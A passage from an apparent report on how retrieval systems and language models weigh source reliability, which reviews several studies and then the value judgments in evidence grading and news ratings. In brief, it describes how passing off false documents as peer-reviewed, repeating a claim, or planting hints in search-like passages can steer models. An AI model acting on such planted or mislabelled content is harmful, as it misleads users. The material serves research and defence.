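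## Weighting sources in retrieval

Labels in training data have only a modest effect on what a model learns, but in retrieval, a reliability rating can affect which documents the model receives and how much it relies on each one.

### Multiplying similarity by a prior

In July 2026, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested ranking by similarity multiplied by a reliability prior. They gave peer-reviewed work a prior of 0.95 and text written by ordinary users a prior of 0.40. A forum post with a similarity of 0.80 to the question scores 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, while a journal article with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 and ranks higher. The article ranks higher whenever its similarity is more than 42% of the post's (0.40/0.95), so an article that barely addresses the question can displace a post that answers it.

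The other priors are 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. An unknown source therefore gets less weight than a forum post, even though there is no evidence that the unknown source is unreliable.

The test used 120 health documents and ten questions on topics such as vaccine safety and drug interactions. The share of relevant documents in the top five results was 48% when ranked by similarity alone and 72% when the priors were added. The researchers judged relevance by topic, regardless of the source. The priors contain no information about topics, so the improvement probably occurred because the relevant documents in this collection tended to come from highly rated types of source. The improvement might disappear in a collection where most of the relevant material came from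 forums.

Ten of the 120 documents made false medical claims and closely matched the questions. Their share of the results fell only from 32% to 28% (from 16 to 14 of the 50 places). Fewer of them appeared for four questions, the same number for four, and more for two. At least one still appeared for every question.

This is a weak result, because all ten false documents were labeled as user-generated or AI-generated text and so had very low priors. But low priors are not enough if a collection has few good documents on a topic. A false post with a similarity of 0.85 scores 0.34 and outranks a journal article on another subject with a similarity of 0.30, which scores 0.29. For the two questions that got worse, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the new ranking pushed out harmless documents from other low-rated sources. For example, a false forum post with a prior of 0.40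 could outrank an accurate page of unknown origin with a prior of 0.35.

The researchers also found that false documents were harder to keep out when given the labels of more reliable sources. The forum post in the first example would score 0.76 if its author passed it off as peer-reviewed, well above the journal article's 0.57. A wide gap between priors improves the ranking when labels are accurate, but it also increases the benefit of faking a label.

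The gap between the highest and lowest priors mattered more than their exact values. On four of the questions, 50% of the top results were relevant without priors. This rose to 55% when the highest and lowest priors differed by only 0.25, and to 80% when they differed by 0.65 or 0.89. Each percentage is based on only 20 results, and the researchers did no significance tests, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

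### An evidence pyramid as a ranking rule

Assigning one prior to each type of source treats all journal articles alike. In *META-RAG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a system that ranks articles by study type, much as an evidence pyramid does. For each question, it fetches 15 articles from a collection of more than four million in PubMed, a database of medical research, and assesses them in three steps.

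The first step rates each article's reliability, giving it one to seven points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. A language model then answers three questions about how well the researchers ran the study, which a plain pyramid leaves out. The recency bonus is crude. The newest evidence on the covid-19 antibody drugs came from laboratory tests, but one extra point would not lift a laboratory study above a trial several levels higher.

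The second step removes articles whose conclusions differ from the rest. The third step uses a language model to compare the people, treatments and outcomes in each article with those in the question. This comparison corresponds to indirectness in GRADE.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with five options each. On 300 questions, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a model from 2024, scored 38.7% with no evidence, 32.6% with articles picked at random from the search results and 44.0% with graded articles. The researchers emphasise the improvement of 11.4 percentage points over random articles, but the improvement over no evidence was 5.3 points. They tried supplying one to four articles and reported the best score, so some of the 5.3 points may be luck.

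The 32.6% figure is doubtful. Llama's four scores with random articles are 25.3%, 29.3%, 31.9% and 32.6%, and the results table gives the same four scores for a different set of questions, MMLU. Two separate tests would be very unlikely to produce four identical scores, so one row is probably a copying error. The table also gives two other models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, identical scores on MedQA when each selected its own articles.

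A larger test on 5,000 MedQA questions is more informative. It used five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024.

| Parameters | No evidence | Random articles | Graded articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24.6% | 23.8% | 25.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.1% | 28.8% | 30.8% |
| 7 billion | 50.6% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| 14 billion | 58.4% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 62.1% | 60.3% | 64.3% |

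Random articles made every model worse, and graded articles worked better than random ones at every model size. But only the two largest models scored more than half a point higher with graded articles than with no evidence, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored more than four points lower. Exam questions may also be a poor test for stronger models. Sun and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini already scores over 90% without evidence and might not improve with it.

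To see which steps mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested Llama 3 again. Its score fell from 44.0% to 40.0% without the reliability ratings, to 38.7% without the removal of outliers, and to 34.7% without the match to the patient. The reliability ratings appear to have contributed least, but with 300 questions, a difference of four or five points could easily be chance. A difference of nine points is less likely to be. Without the match to the patient, Llama 3 did worse than it had with no evidence at all, so even highly rated articles may lower accuracy if they are about the wrong patients.

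### An outlier rule that favours the majority

META-RAG's second step adapts a formula from meta-analysis, and the change affects which articles it keeps. The system turns each answer option into a claim, and a language model marks each article as supporting the claim (1), opposing it (0) or irrelevant. The formula then estimates τ², the disagreement between articles beyond what chance would produce. The system recalculates τ² with each article left out in turn, and treats an article as an outlier if leaving it out reduces τ² by more than a set proportion.

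An ordinary meta-analysis weights studies by their precision. Sun and colleagues found that most articles did not report the standard errors needed for this, so they gave every article the same variance, σ. The formula then reduces to

τ² = s² − σ, or zero if that is negative

where s² is the ordinary sample variance of the ones and zeros. Suppose four articles support a claim, one opposes it, and σ is 0.05. Then s² is 0.20 and τ² is 0.15.

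| Article left out | Remaining articles | s² | τ² | Change in τ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that opposes the claim | 4 for, 0 against | 0 | 0 | Falls by 100% |
| One that supports the claim | 3 for, 1 against | 0.25 | 0.20 | Rises by 33% |

The same holds for any split. With equal variances, leaving out an article can reduce τ² only if that article is in the minority, so the rule identifies outliers by counting the articles on each side. The opposing article might report a large trial with a standard error of 1 point, while the other four report small trials with standard errors of 4 points. Precision weighting would give the large trial 80% of the total weight, but META-RAG would treat it as the outlier.

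The system could still keep the large trial, because it keeps outliers whose reliability scores are high enough. The published algorithm also checks each article against every answer option and keeps any that pass on at least one, so it probably removes fewer articles than this example suggests.

When studies conflict and reviewers cannot explain why, GRADE lowers the certainty rating but keeps the studies. META-RAG can instead remove the conflicting article, so the documents passed to the model show no sign that researchers disagree. If most of the retrieved articles repeat the same mistake, META-RAG could remove an article that corrects it.

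### Learning the weights from data

In *META-RAG*, the researchers chose the points for each level themselves. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, object that such weights have no theoretical justification and cannot adapt to different fields. Their system, which answers questions about sports rehabilitation, learns how much each grade should count. The researchers fixed the order of the five grades, with guidelines first, followed by systematic reviews, randomised trials, cohort studies and other research. A passage's score is

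Score = a × similarity + u

where u depends on the passage's grade. The system learns a and the values of u from pairs of passages in which one supports the reference answer and the other does not. As in *Edu-QuRating*, the difference between two scores gives the probability that the first passage is the one to prefer. For example, if two passages are equally similar to the question and their values of u differ by 0.5, the one with the higher grade has a 62% chance of being the supporting passage. If grades gave no clue about which passages supported the answers, the learned values of u would be close to equal and the ranking would depend on similarity.

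On 327 test questions, ranking by similarity alone put the supporting passage above the other passage in 52.3% of pairs. Hand-set weights raised this to 58.6%, and learned weights raised it to 64.1%. However, the better ranking had little effect on the answers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the learned weights, the share of key facts that the answers covered fell from 83.0% to 82.2%, and faithfulness to the retrieved documents fell from 81.9% to 81.8%.

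The weights had slightly more effect on the score for whether answers concerned the right patients, treatments and outcomes. Without the weights, this score fell from 78.8% to 76.8%. It fell to 70.1% when the researchers instead removed the part of the system that organises documents by patient, treatment and outcome. As in *META-RAG*, a source's fit to the question mattered more than its grade.

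The learned weights reflect which grades of document tend to support the reference answers, not how reliable the documents are. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, labeled which passages supported those answers, and people independently checked a sample of 80 questions. If a guideline and the reference answer shared an error, the error would count in the guideline's favor during training.

Hwang and colleagues estimate each source's reliability with a form of truth discovery, in which the sources vote on a set of factual questions. After each round, a source's new weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources and w is the fraction of the time that the source agreed with the winning answers. Questions on which the source had nothing relevant do not count toward w.

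One example asks when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Of six sources, three had no answer, two gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017, which was correct. A simple majority vote picks the wrong date. The system had estimated the accuracy of the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32, and that of the correct source at 0.89. With six sources, these become weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so the correct answer wins by 4.34 to 1.48.

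Hwang and colleagues tested the method on artificial sources, using 200 questions to learn the weights and 1,400 to test them. The language models were all from 2024 or earlier. In one test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Simple voting became much worse once more than four sources were unreliable, while the learned weights continued to work well. The weights presumably worked because the unreliable sources often gave different wrong answers instead of copying one another.

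In a test with 1,000 sources, GPT-4o-mini was right 68.9% of the time when it used the four most reliable sources. Its accuracy rose to 76.8% when the system skipped sources with nothing relevant and used the four most reliable of the rest. Using all 1,000 sources raised accuracy only to 78.0% and required the model to process more than 100 times as much text.

The researchers also tried the method on two politicians and a social media account that posts breaking news. The system estimated that 17.5% of the first politician's claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For the second politician, the figures were 53.9% and 60.6%. For the social media account, the estimate was 66.0%, and the researchers' own checks gave 73.8%.

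These estimates are fairly close, but the system looked up the claims in Google News, which may have returned reports by the same fact-checkers. The politicians' figures also cover only claims that PolitiFact chose to check, so they do not measure how often either politician tells the truth overall. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare. These topics would include many medical questions.

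### How much models weigh sources as they read

Even with a good ranking, the model must still weigh several documents against one another and against what it learned in training. Ashkinaze and colleagues studied this in *Learn2Discern*, a benchmark from July 2026. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as a country's pupil-teacher ratio in a given year. They then told it that a named news site had reported a figure, and asked again. The figure was either the true answer or that answer multiplied or divided by two or three.

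The researchers ran about 670,000 trials with 13 models and 132 news sites. They divided the sites evenly between high and low reliability, with three levels of popularity in each group. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, to GPT-5, released in August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

A model that weighed sources well would change its answer more in response to more reliable sites. But the size of the change was barely correlated with a site's reliability (0.03) and only slightly more with its popularity (0.07).

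These correlations may understate the effect of the source, because they combine questions whose answers are on very different scales. Even a small change to a country's population is numerically far larger than any change to a percentage. Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared reliable and unreliable sites on the same question with the same degree of error, which avoids this problem. Each model changed its answer more for the reliable site in only 51% or 52% of comparisons, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%.

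Larger and newer models were generally better at resisting false claims. When GPT-5's first answer was correct, it kept that answer 92% of the time after seeing a false figure, compared with 53% for the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-5's correlation with source reliability was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o, also from 2024. Newer models seem to reject false claims because they know more, which is little help on questions they can't answer without looking something up.

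The models might have been ignoring the source because they had only the user's claim about what it said. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, that the figure came from the models' own web search. This made no significant difference.

Some instructions did help. When the researchers asked models to rate the site's reliability before answering again, the correlation with actual reliability rose to 0.09. The correlation with the models' own ratings was 0.46, so the models used their ratings to some extent, but the ratings were only moderately accurate. Telling models to update more for more reliable sources, as Bayes' rule requires, also improved their use of sources, but it made them change their answers too readily and abandon more correct ones. Asking a model whether its first answer had been right helped it keep correct answers, and asking it to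 reason step by step improved its response to true and false claims.

Models distinguish more clearly between broad types of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or organisation. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how this changed the probability of each answer. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2024 and 2025. Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

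The two studies are compatible because a model can give more weight to a government registry than to a stranger even if it cannot identify which of two news sites makes more errors. The facts in the second study were also fictional, so the models had no prior information to check the sources against.

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could override these preferences and make models switch to that claim. A retrieval system that returns several copies of the same myth might therefore cancel the effect of a better source retrieved with them. Further training reduced this bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources. Removing duplicate documents before the model reads them would be a simpler precaution, but it would not catch the same myth in different words.

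### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models follow explicit instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources. They had GPT-4o write documents in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan and a fan fiction site, along with rambling texts of unknown origin. The documents described fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models could not already know the answers. Each document came with a web address, and they mixed in irrelevant pages as a search engine might.

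In the first of three tasks, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say that it did not know. In the second, a trustworthy and an untrustworthy document gave different answers. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the untrustworthy document. The table gives error rates when the untrustworthy document was a 4chan post and, in the last two tasks, the trustworthy one was from *Britannica*. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o date from 2024 and the others from 2025.

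| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from the post | 90.5% | 99.5% | 37.3% | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Choose *Britannica* over the post | 18.3% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Keep the post out of a summary | 45.7% | 19.7% | 6.7% | 23.7% | 40.7% |

All five models usually chose the better source when the two contradicted each other, but four of them almost always repeated the post's claim when it was the only answer available. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, do better. That is clearly true of the second task, but on the third, OpenAI's two reasoning models, o4-mini and o3, made more errors than its non-reasoning model, GPT-4o.

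The models could tell the sources apart when asked directly. In one test, the researchers inserted conflicting statements about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt into real news articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer, citing the disagreement between the documents, yet it rated the Reuters article as more trustworthy than the other one. In another case, Gemini's reasoning included a note that fan fiction is not a factual source and should be used with caution, but its final summary included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story.

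These results show a weakness in ranking by multiplied priors. If the only pages about an obscure remedy come from shops that sell it, a low prior reduces all their scores by the same factor, and they stay at the top. The model's task is then similar to the first one, which most models failed. A developer could set a minimum score and return nothing when no document reaches it, but this would also withhold the answer whenever the low-rated pages were right.

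### Advice declared to be worthless

A developer might instead state a source's reliability as a number in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (October 2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues tested how three small models respond to such statements. The models were Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, both from 2026, and SmolLM3 3B, from 2025. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions with four options and sampled hundreds of answers to each question, with and without a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain option was right.

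They measured the effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the suggested option. The professor's hint had the largest effect, but the dog's hint had about as much effect as the friend's. In Qwen and Gemma, the dog's hint raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average. An increase of 2 raises the probability of choosing an option from 25% to 71%.

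The researchers then told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the adviser was. Suppose an adviser is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The adviser names a given option with probability r if it is correct, and (1 − r)/3 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the advice should therefore multiply the odds of that option by

3r / (1 − r)

At an accuracy of 25%, which is no better than guessing, this equals 1, so the advice should have no effect. Below 25%, the advice should make the model less likely to choose the suggested option. Yet both models became more likely to choose it in these cases, even when the stated accuracy was zero.

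Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the multiplier 361-fold, but it increased only about 4.3-fold in Qwen and 1.5-fold in Gemma. The models responded correctly to direct denials, becoming less likely to choose an option after a hint that it was not the answer. They seem to have had more trouble working out what a low accuracy implies.

Describing the adviser as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model reduced the effect but did not remove it. The average increase was still 0.44, enough to raise a probability from 25% to 34%. Guo and colleagues also placed hints inside passages that looked like search results. A warning not to trust the passage weakened the hint's effect, but the models were still considerably more likely to choose the suggested option.

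These models have only two to four billion parameters, and larger ones may respond better to stated reliability. Training can also help. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* taught a model to use credibility marks. Until a developer has tested how well a particular model responds to stated reliability, it is safer to apply reliability weights in ordinary software. Hwang and colleagues' weighted voting does this, so the model never has to judge how much each source should count. With 1,000 sources, their method averaged almost nine model calls per question.

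## The value judgments in reliability ratings

A developer who applies reliability weights in ordinary software controls exactly how much each source counts, but someone still has to choose the weights. That choice depends partly on facts about how often a source is right and partly on value judgments about how much doubt is acceptable and which mistakes would be worst.

### How much evidence is enough

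In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when it is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

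A simple calculation shows how the seriousness of each mistake sets the standard of evidence. Suppose a claim has a probability p of being true. Acting on it does harm A if it is false, and ignoring it does harm B if it is true. Acting does less harm on average when (1 − p) × A is smaller than p × B, which means

p > A / (A + B)

If acting on a false claim is as bad as ignoring a true one, any probability above 50% is enough to justify acting on the claim. If it is 19 times as bad, the probability has to exceed 95%. A page with an 80% chance of being right could therefore be good enough for a museum's opening hours but far too doubtful for a child's dose of a medicine. A developer who removes every page below a fixed cutoff applies the same standard to both.

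Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report the probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports that number.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. In one example, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours raises the risk of unnecessary regulation, while counting them as healthy raises the risk that regulators will miss a real danger.

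People who rate sources have to decide what counts as an error. If a rater checks 100 claims from a website and finds 85 true, five false and ten misleading, the site's error rate is 5% if only the false claims count and 15% if the misleading ones do too. A rater who worries most about misinformation will prefer the higher figure, and one who worries most about silencing legitimate sources will prefer the lower one.

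### Choices inside a GRADE rating

In GRADE, value judgments begin with the choice of outcomes. If reviewers of a cancer drug rate the evidence on survival but not on fatigue, readers get no grade for a harm that some patients care about a lot.

Guyatt and colleagues call the choice of threshold a value judgment too, and advise reviewers to use the values of patients or others the decision affects. Reviewers can try to avoid the judgment by asking only whether the treatment has any effect, but when the estimate is close to zero, they still have to decide the largest effect that counts as "little or no difference".

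The table applies Core GRADE's rules to the pneumonia trials, in which corticosteroids led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer). It shows the results for four minimal important differences, assuming that reviewers have no concerns besides imprecision.

| Smallest important difference (deaths per 1,000) | Conclusion that reviewers rate | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Certainty |
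|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The benefit is important | No | High |
| 10 | The benefit is important | Yes | Moderate |
| 40 | The benefit is unimportant | Yes | Moderate |
| 60 | The benefit is unimportant | No | High |

The same trials can therefore give high certainty that the benefit is important or high certainty that it is not. The last two rows are unrealistic for deaths, since nobody would dismiss 50 per 1,000 as unimportant, but they would be reasonable for an outcome like mild nausea. A developer who stored only the word "high" could not tell the first row from the last.

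The width of the confidence interval also depends on a convention. Reviewers normally use 95% intervals, but they could use 99% intervals for more protection against chance. The interval for pneumonia implies a standard error of about 11.7 deaths per 1,000, so a 99% interval would run from about 59 fewer deaths per 1,000 to one more. Because that range includes zero, reviewers who had been highly certain that the drugs reduce deaths would have to lower their rating to moderate.

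Once reviewers have fixed the thresholds, the data limit which grades they can give, so these choices don't make GRADE arbitrary. But a developer who copies the grades also adopts the thresholds, usually without knowing whose values they reflect.

### What a trials-first order favours

Giving randomised trials a higher starting rating than observational studies guards against confounding, but it also favours questions that researchers can study with trials. Nobody can ethically assign children to breathe polluted air, and few people would follow an assigned diet for 30 years.

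Trials of small, slow effects are also very expensive. Suppose a painkiller lowers pain by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and patients' scores have a standard deviation of 20. By the standard formula, a trial with about 125 people, which might last only a few weeks, has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a change in diet lowers the risk of death over ten years from 5% to 4.5%, a trial would need about 57,000 people for a decade to have the same chance of detecting it. A company that owns a patent on a drug also has a reason to pay for trials, while a dietary change such as eating more beans has no patent owner with that incentive.

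A corpus weighted by study design would give more influence to research on marketable drugs than to research on diet, pollution or nursing care, even where the drug matters less to people's health. The developer might have intended only to favour sound methods.

### Red meat

In 2019 Johnston and colleagues in the NutriRECS group published a guideline in *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggesting that adults continue to eat their current amounts of red and processed meat. They called this a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. Their reviews had found that people who ate less meat had slightly lower risks of heart disease, diabetes and death from cancer, but these findings came mostly from cohort studies. The panel also considered evidence that many meat eaters enjoy meat and don't want to give it up. It left the environment and animal welfare out of its decision.

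Critics, including nutrition researchers at Harvard, argued that a scheme designed around drug trials was wrong for nutrition. Long randomised trials of meat are impractical, so the evidence will probably never earn a high grade, however many cohort studies find the same result. They also objected that the largest trial in the reviews tested a low-fat diet, and its two groups differed only slightly in how much meat they ate.

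The panel's defenders replied that the evidence is still uncertain even if trials are difficult to run. Meat eaters may smoke more and exercise less, and researchers may not fully adjust for these differences. The defenders think people deserve an honest account of the uncertainty before anyone asks them to give up a food they enjoy.

In comparisons of nutrition trials with cohort studies, the results agree on average, which favours the critics. But results from individual pairs of studies can differ by much more than the difference in risk between people who eat more and less meat, so a cohort study could easily show a harm of this size when none exists.

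Much of the remaining disagreement concerns values. Suppose eating less meat would prevent five deaths per 1,000 people over a lifetime. Someone who loves meat might reasonably decide that the benefit is too small and uncertain to justify eating less. A health ministry responsible for 200 million adults could possibly prevent a million deaths. NutriRECS deliberately took the individual's point of view, while many of its critics took a public health view.

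### Youth gender medicine

The dispute over puberty blockers and hormones for adolescents with gender dysphoria shows even more clearly that a grade does not determine a policy. Gender dysphoria is distress about a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their sex. Systematic reviews have generally rated the evidence on the treatments' benefits as low or very low certainty, and people on opposite sides of the dispute cite this finding.

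Supporters of restrictions argue that doctors should not routinely give young people treatments with uncertain benefits and possibly lasting effects on fertility and bone health. They also say that some patients may later regret treatment, and that adolescents may not be able to consent to such consequences. In England, the Cass Review, an independent inquiry into youth gender services, concluded in 2024 that the evidence was weak, and the health service stopped routinely prescribing puberty blockers outside research. Many US states went further and banned the treatments for minors. The US Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban in June 2025.

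Supporters of access reply that withholding treatment is also a decision with lasting effects, because puberty causes physical changes that may be hard to reverse and that some patients find very distressing. They point out that doctors treat children for many conditions on low-certainty evidence. Randomised trials would also be difficult, since patients would soon know whether they had received a puberty blocker and might leave the trial if they had not. The Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline suggested puberty blockers for carefully selected adolescents, while rating the evidence as low quality.

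In August 2025, Guyatt and colleagues at McMaster University objected to the use of their systematic reviews of these treatments to justify bans. They argued that low certainty does not make a treatment bad care, and that patients and clinicians often have good reasons to choose treatments with uncertain benefits. They considered it unconscionable to forbid the care because of low certainty.

The statement is right that low certainty alone cannot justify a ban, but nor can low certainty alone justify offering the treatment. Guyatt and colleagues also make a value judgment when they give great weight to decisions that patients and clinicians make together. Their opponents question whether adolescents can make this decision, and a grade for the treatment's effects cannot settle that question. In the earlier formula, people can agree on p and still disagree about A and B.

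This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn grades into weights. Reducing the weight of every document on the question would leave the balance among them unchanged, as with the herb for colds. If the developer reduced the weight of only the documents recommending treatment, or only those recommending restrictions, it would be using the rating as an excuse to choose a policy.

### Whose writing and which people filters remove

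Quality filters contain value judgments that their developers may not have made deliberately. Gururangan and colleagues found that their version of the GPT-3 filter favoured some students' writing over others'. They compared the filter's average scores for newspapers from 968 US high schools with data about the schools and their areas.

School newspapers scored higher if they came from larger schools or from areas that were more urban, had more expensive homes or had more adults with degrees. Each difference was modest. Average scores rose by about one percentage point with each doubling of home values, each fourfold increase in school size, or each 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. But these advantages often occur together. By the study's estimates, a newspaper from an entirely urban county would score about 15 points higher than one from an entirely rural county if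 its school also had 16 times as many students, local homes were worth eight times as much, and 70% of local adults had degrees instead of 20%.

Together, the measured features explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location is a poor predictor of its score. The schools also all used the same website template, so they were not a random sample. The pattern is still a concern because it appeared even though the filter had no information about the authors. Gururangan and colleagues argue that relatively privileged people write most of the text in the filter's reference set.

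A rural student can report a school closure as accurately as an urban student. If the filter removes the rural report, the model may lose the only account of the event. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus suits every purpose and urge developers to document how they select text.

Filters intended to reduce harm have different effects. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) matched people's names in samples of web pages to a database of 10.8 million people. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. They applied seven filters and counted how many mentions of each group the filters removed. One group, "post-colonial", covers people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in Western ones.

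| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, popular web pages as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The harm filters remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men, as Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise, but the effect on the whole corpus is small. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the word list, the harm filter that removes the most. The quality classifier in the last row raises their share to 24.7%, so a developer who applied both kinds of filter could end up with a larger share of mentions of women than in the unfiltered corpus.

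The totals can hide larger effects on particular subjects. The word list often matched sexual terms, and among Western women, it and the other harm filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation. Another word list often matched "slave" and "blacks", so it could remove a history of slavery along with racist abuse. It also matched the phrase "married to". A developer who chooses a list is deciding which kinds of harm matter and how much legitimate text to lose to avoid them.

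The quality classifiers were poor substitutes for harm filters. The one that used Wikipedia as its reference set kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The study covers only people well known enough to be in the database, and text that mentions people may follow different patterns from text they write.

### NewsGuard and the US government

If ratings contain value judgments, people will disagree about who should make those judgments. The dispute over NewsGuard, which scores news sites, has reached a US appeals court. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that NewsGuard previously sold its ratings to advertisers and began offering them to AI companies in February 2023.

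Conservative critics accuse NewsGuard of political bias. In *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, Vazquez (2023) reported that liberal outlets scored an average of 25 points higher than right-leaning ones on NewsGuard's 100-point scale. Sibarium objects that the company rates *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, as more than twice as reliable as Newsmax, a conservative American outlet. NewsGuard replies that many major left-leaning outlets score lower than comparable right-leaning ones.

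Neither argument settles whether the ratings are biased. A gap of 25 points could come from prejudice, from real differences in accuracy or from the choice of outlets to compare. Examples of low-scoring left-leaning outlets do not rule out bias on average. A better test would have fact-checkers assess a random sample of claims from each outlet without knowing where the claims came from. Even that might not resolve the comparison with *China Daily*, because a state newspaper could be accurate about trade figures and deeply misleading about its own government.

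The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, had earlier publicly accused the company of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026. In *Why We've Just Sued the Government* (Brill and Crovitz, 2026), the company's chief executives describe a campaign to use government power against its journalism.

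The FTC also restricted how advertising agencies could use ratings. In 2025 it approved a merger between two large agencies, Omnicom and IPG, on the condition that the combined company not withhold advertising from publishers because of the publishers' political views, unless an individual advertiser expressly asks it to (FTC, 2025). In April 2026 the FTC and a group of states accused three other agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding on common "brand safety" standards (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, *Nebraska Joins FTC and Coalition of States to Restore Competition*, 2026).

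The three agencies agreed to settle. The trade publication MediaPost reports that the proposed terms barred them from directing advertising according to another organisation's journalistic standards and from using lists of approved or excluded publishers unless a client expressly asked for one. The FTC later reached a similar agreement with a fourth agency, Havas.

After the April settlement, the FTC told the court that it no longer needed NewsGuard's records and dropped its demand for them. NewsGuard argued that the settlement made its position worse by discouraging agencies from buying its ratings. A federal judge refused to block the FTC's actions for now because the company had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm it had suffered at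 a hearing on 6 October 2026. The judges did not decide the appeal at that hearing.

Both sides raise a legitimate concern. Competing agencies that agree to use the same ratings can together cut off a publisher's income, even if the ratings are honest. A government that dislikes a rating company's opinions can badly damage the company by making customers afraid to use its ratings. The orders apply to advertising agencies, not to AI developers, but a few developers supply most of the models people use. If they all adopted one company's ratings, a low score could reduce a publisher's influence on nearly every chatbot.

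If the decision were left to government, an official who could penalise inaccurate answers would have to judge which sources were accurate, including the government's own. In July 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on a policy statement about the accuracy of AI systems. *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (Masnick, 2026) argues that the policy would let the agency punish developers for answers that conflict with the administration's politics. Masnick is a strong critic of the FTC, and the agency presents the policy as consumer protection.

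### When an official source changes

A change to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) website in November 2025 is a test case for grading official sources. The site had long stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC revised the page to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading but added an asterisk and a note saying this was because of an agreement with a senator. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change.

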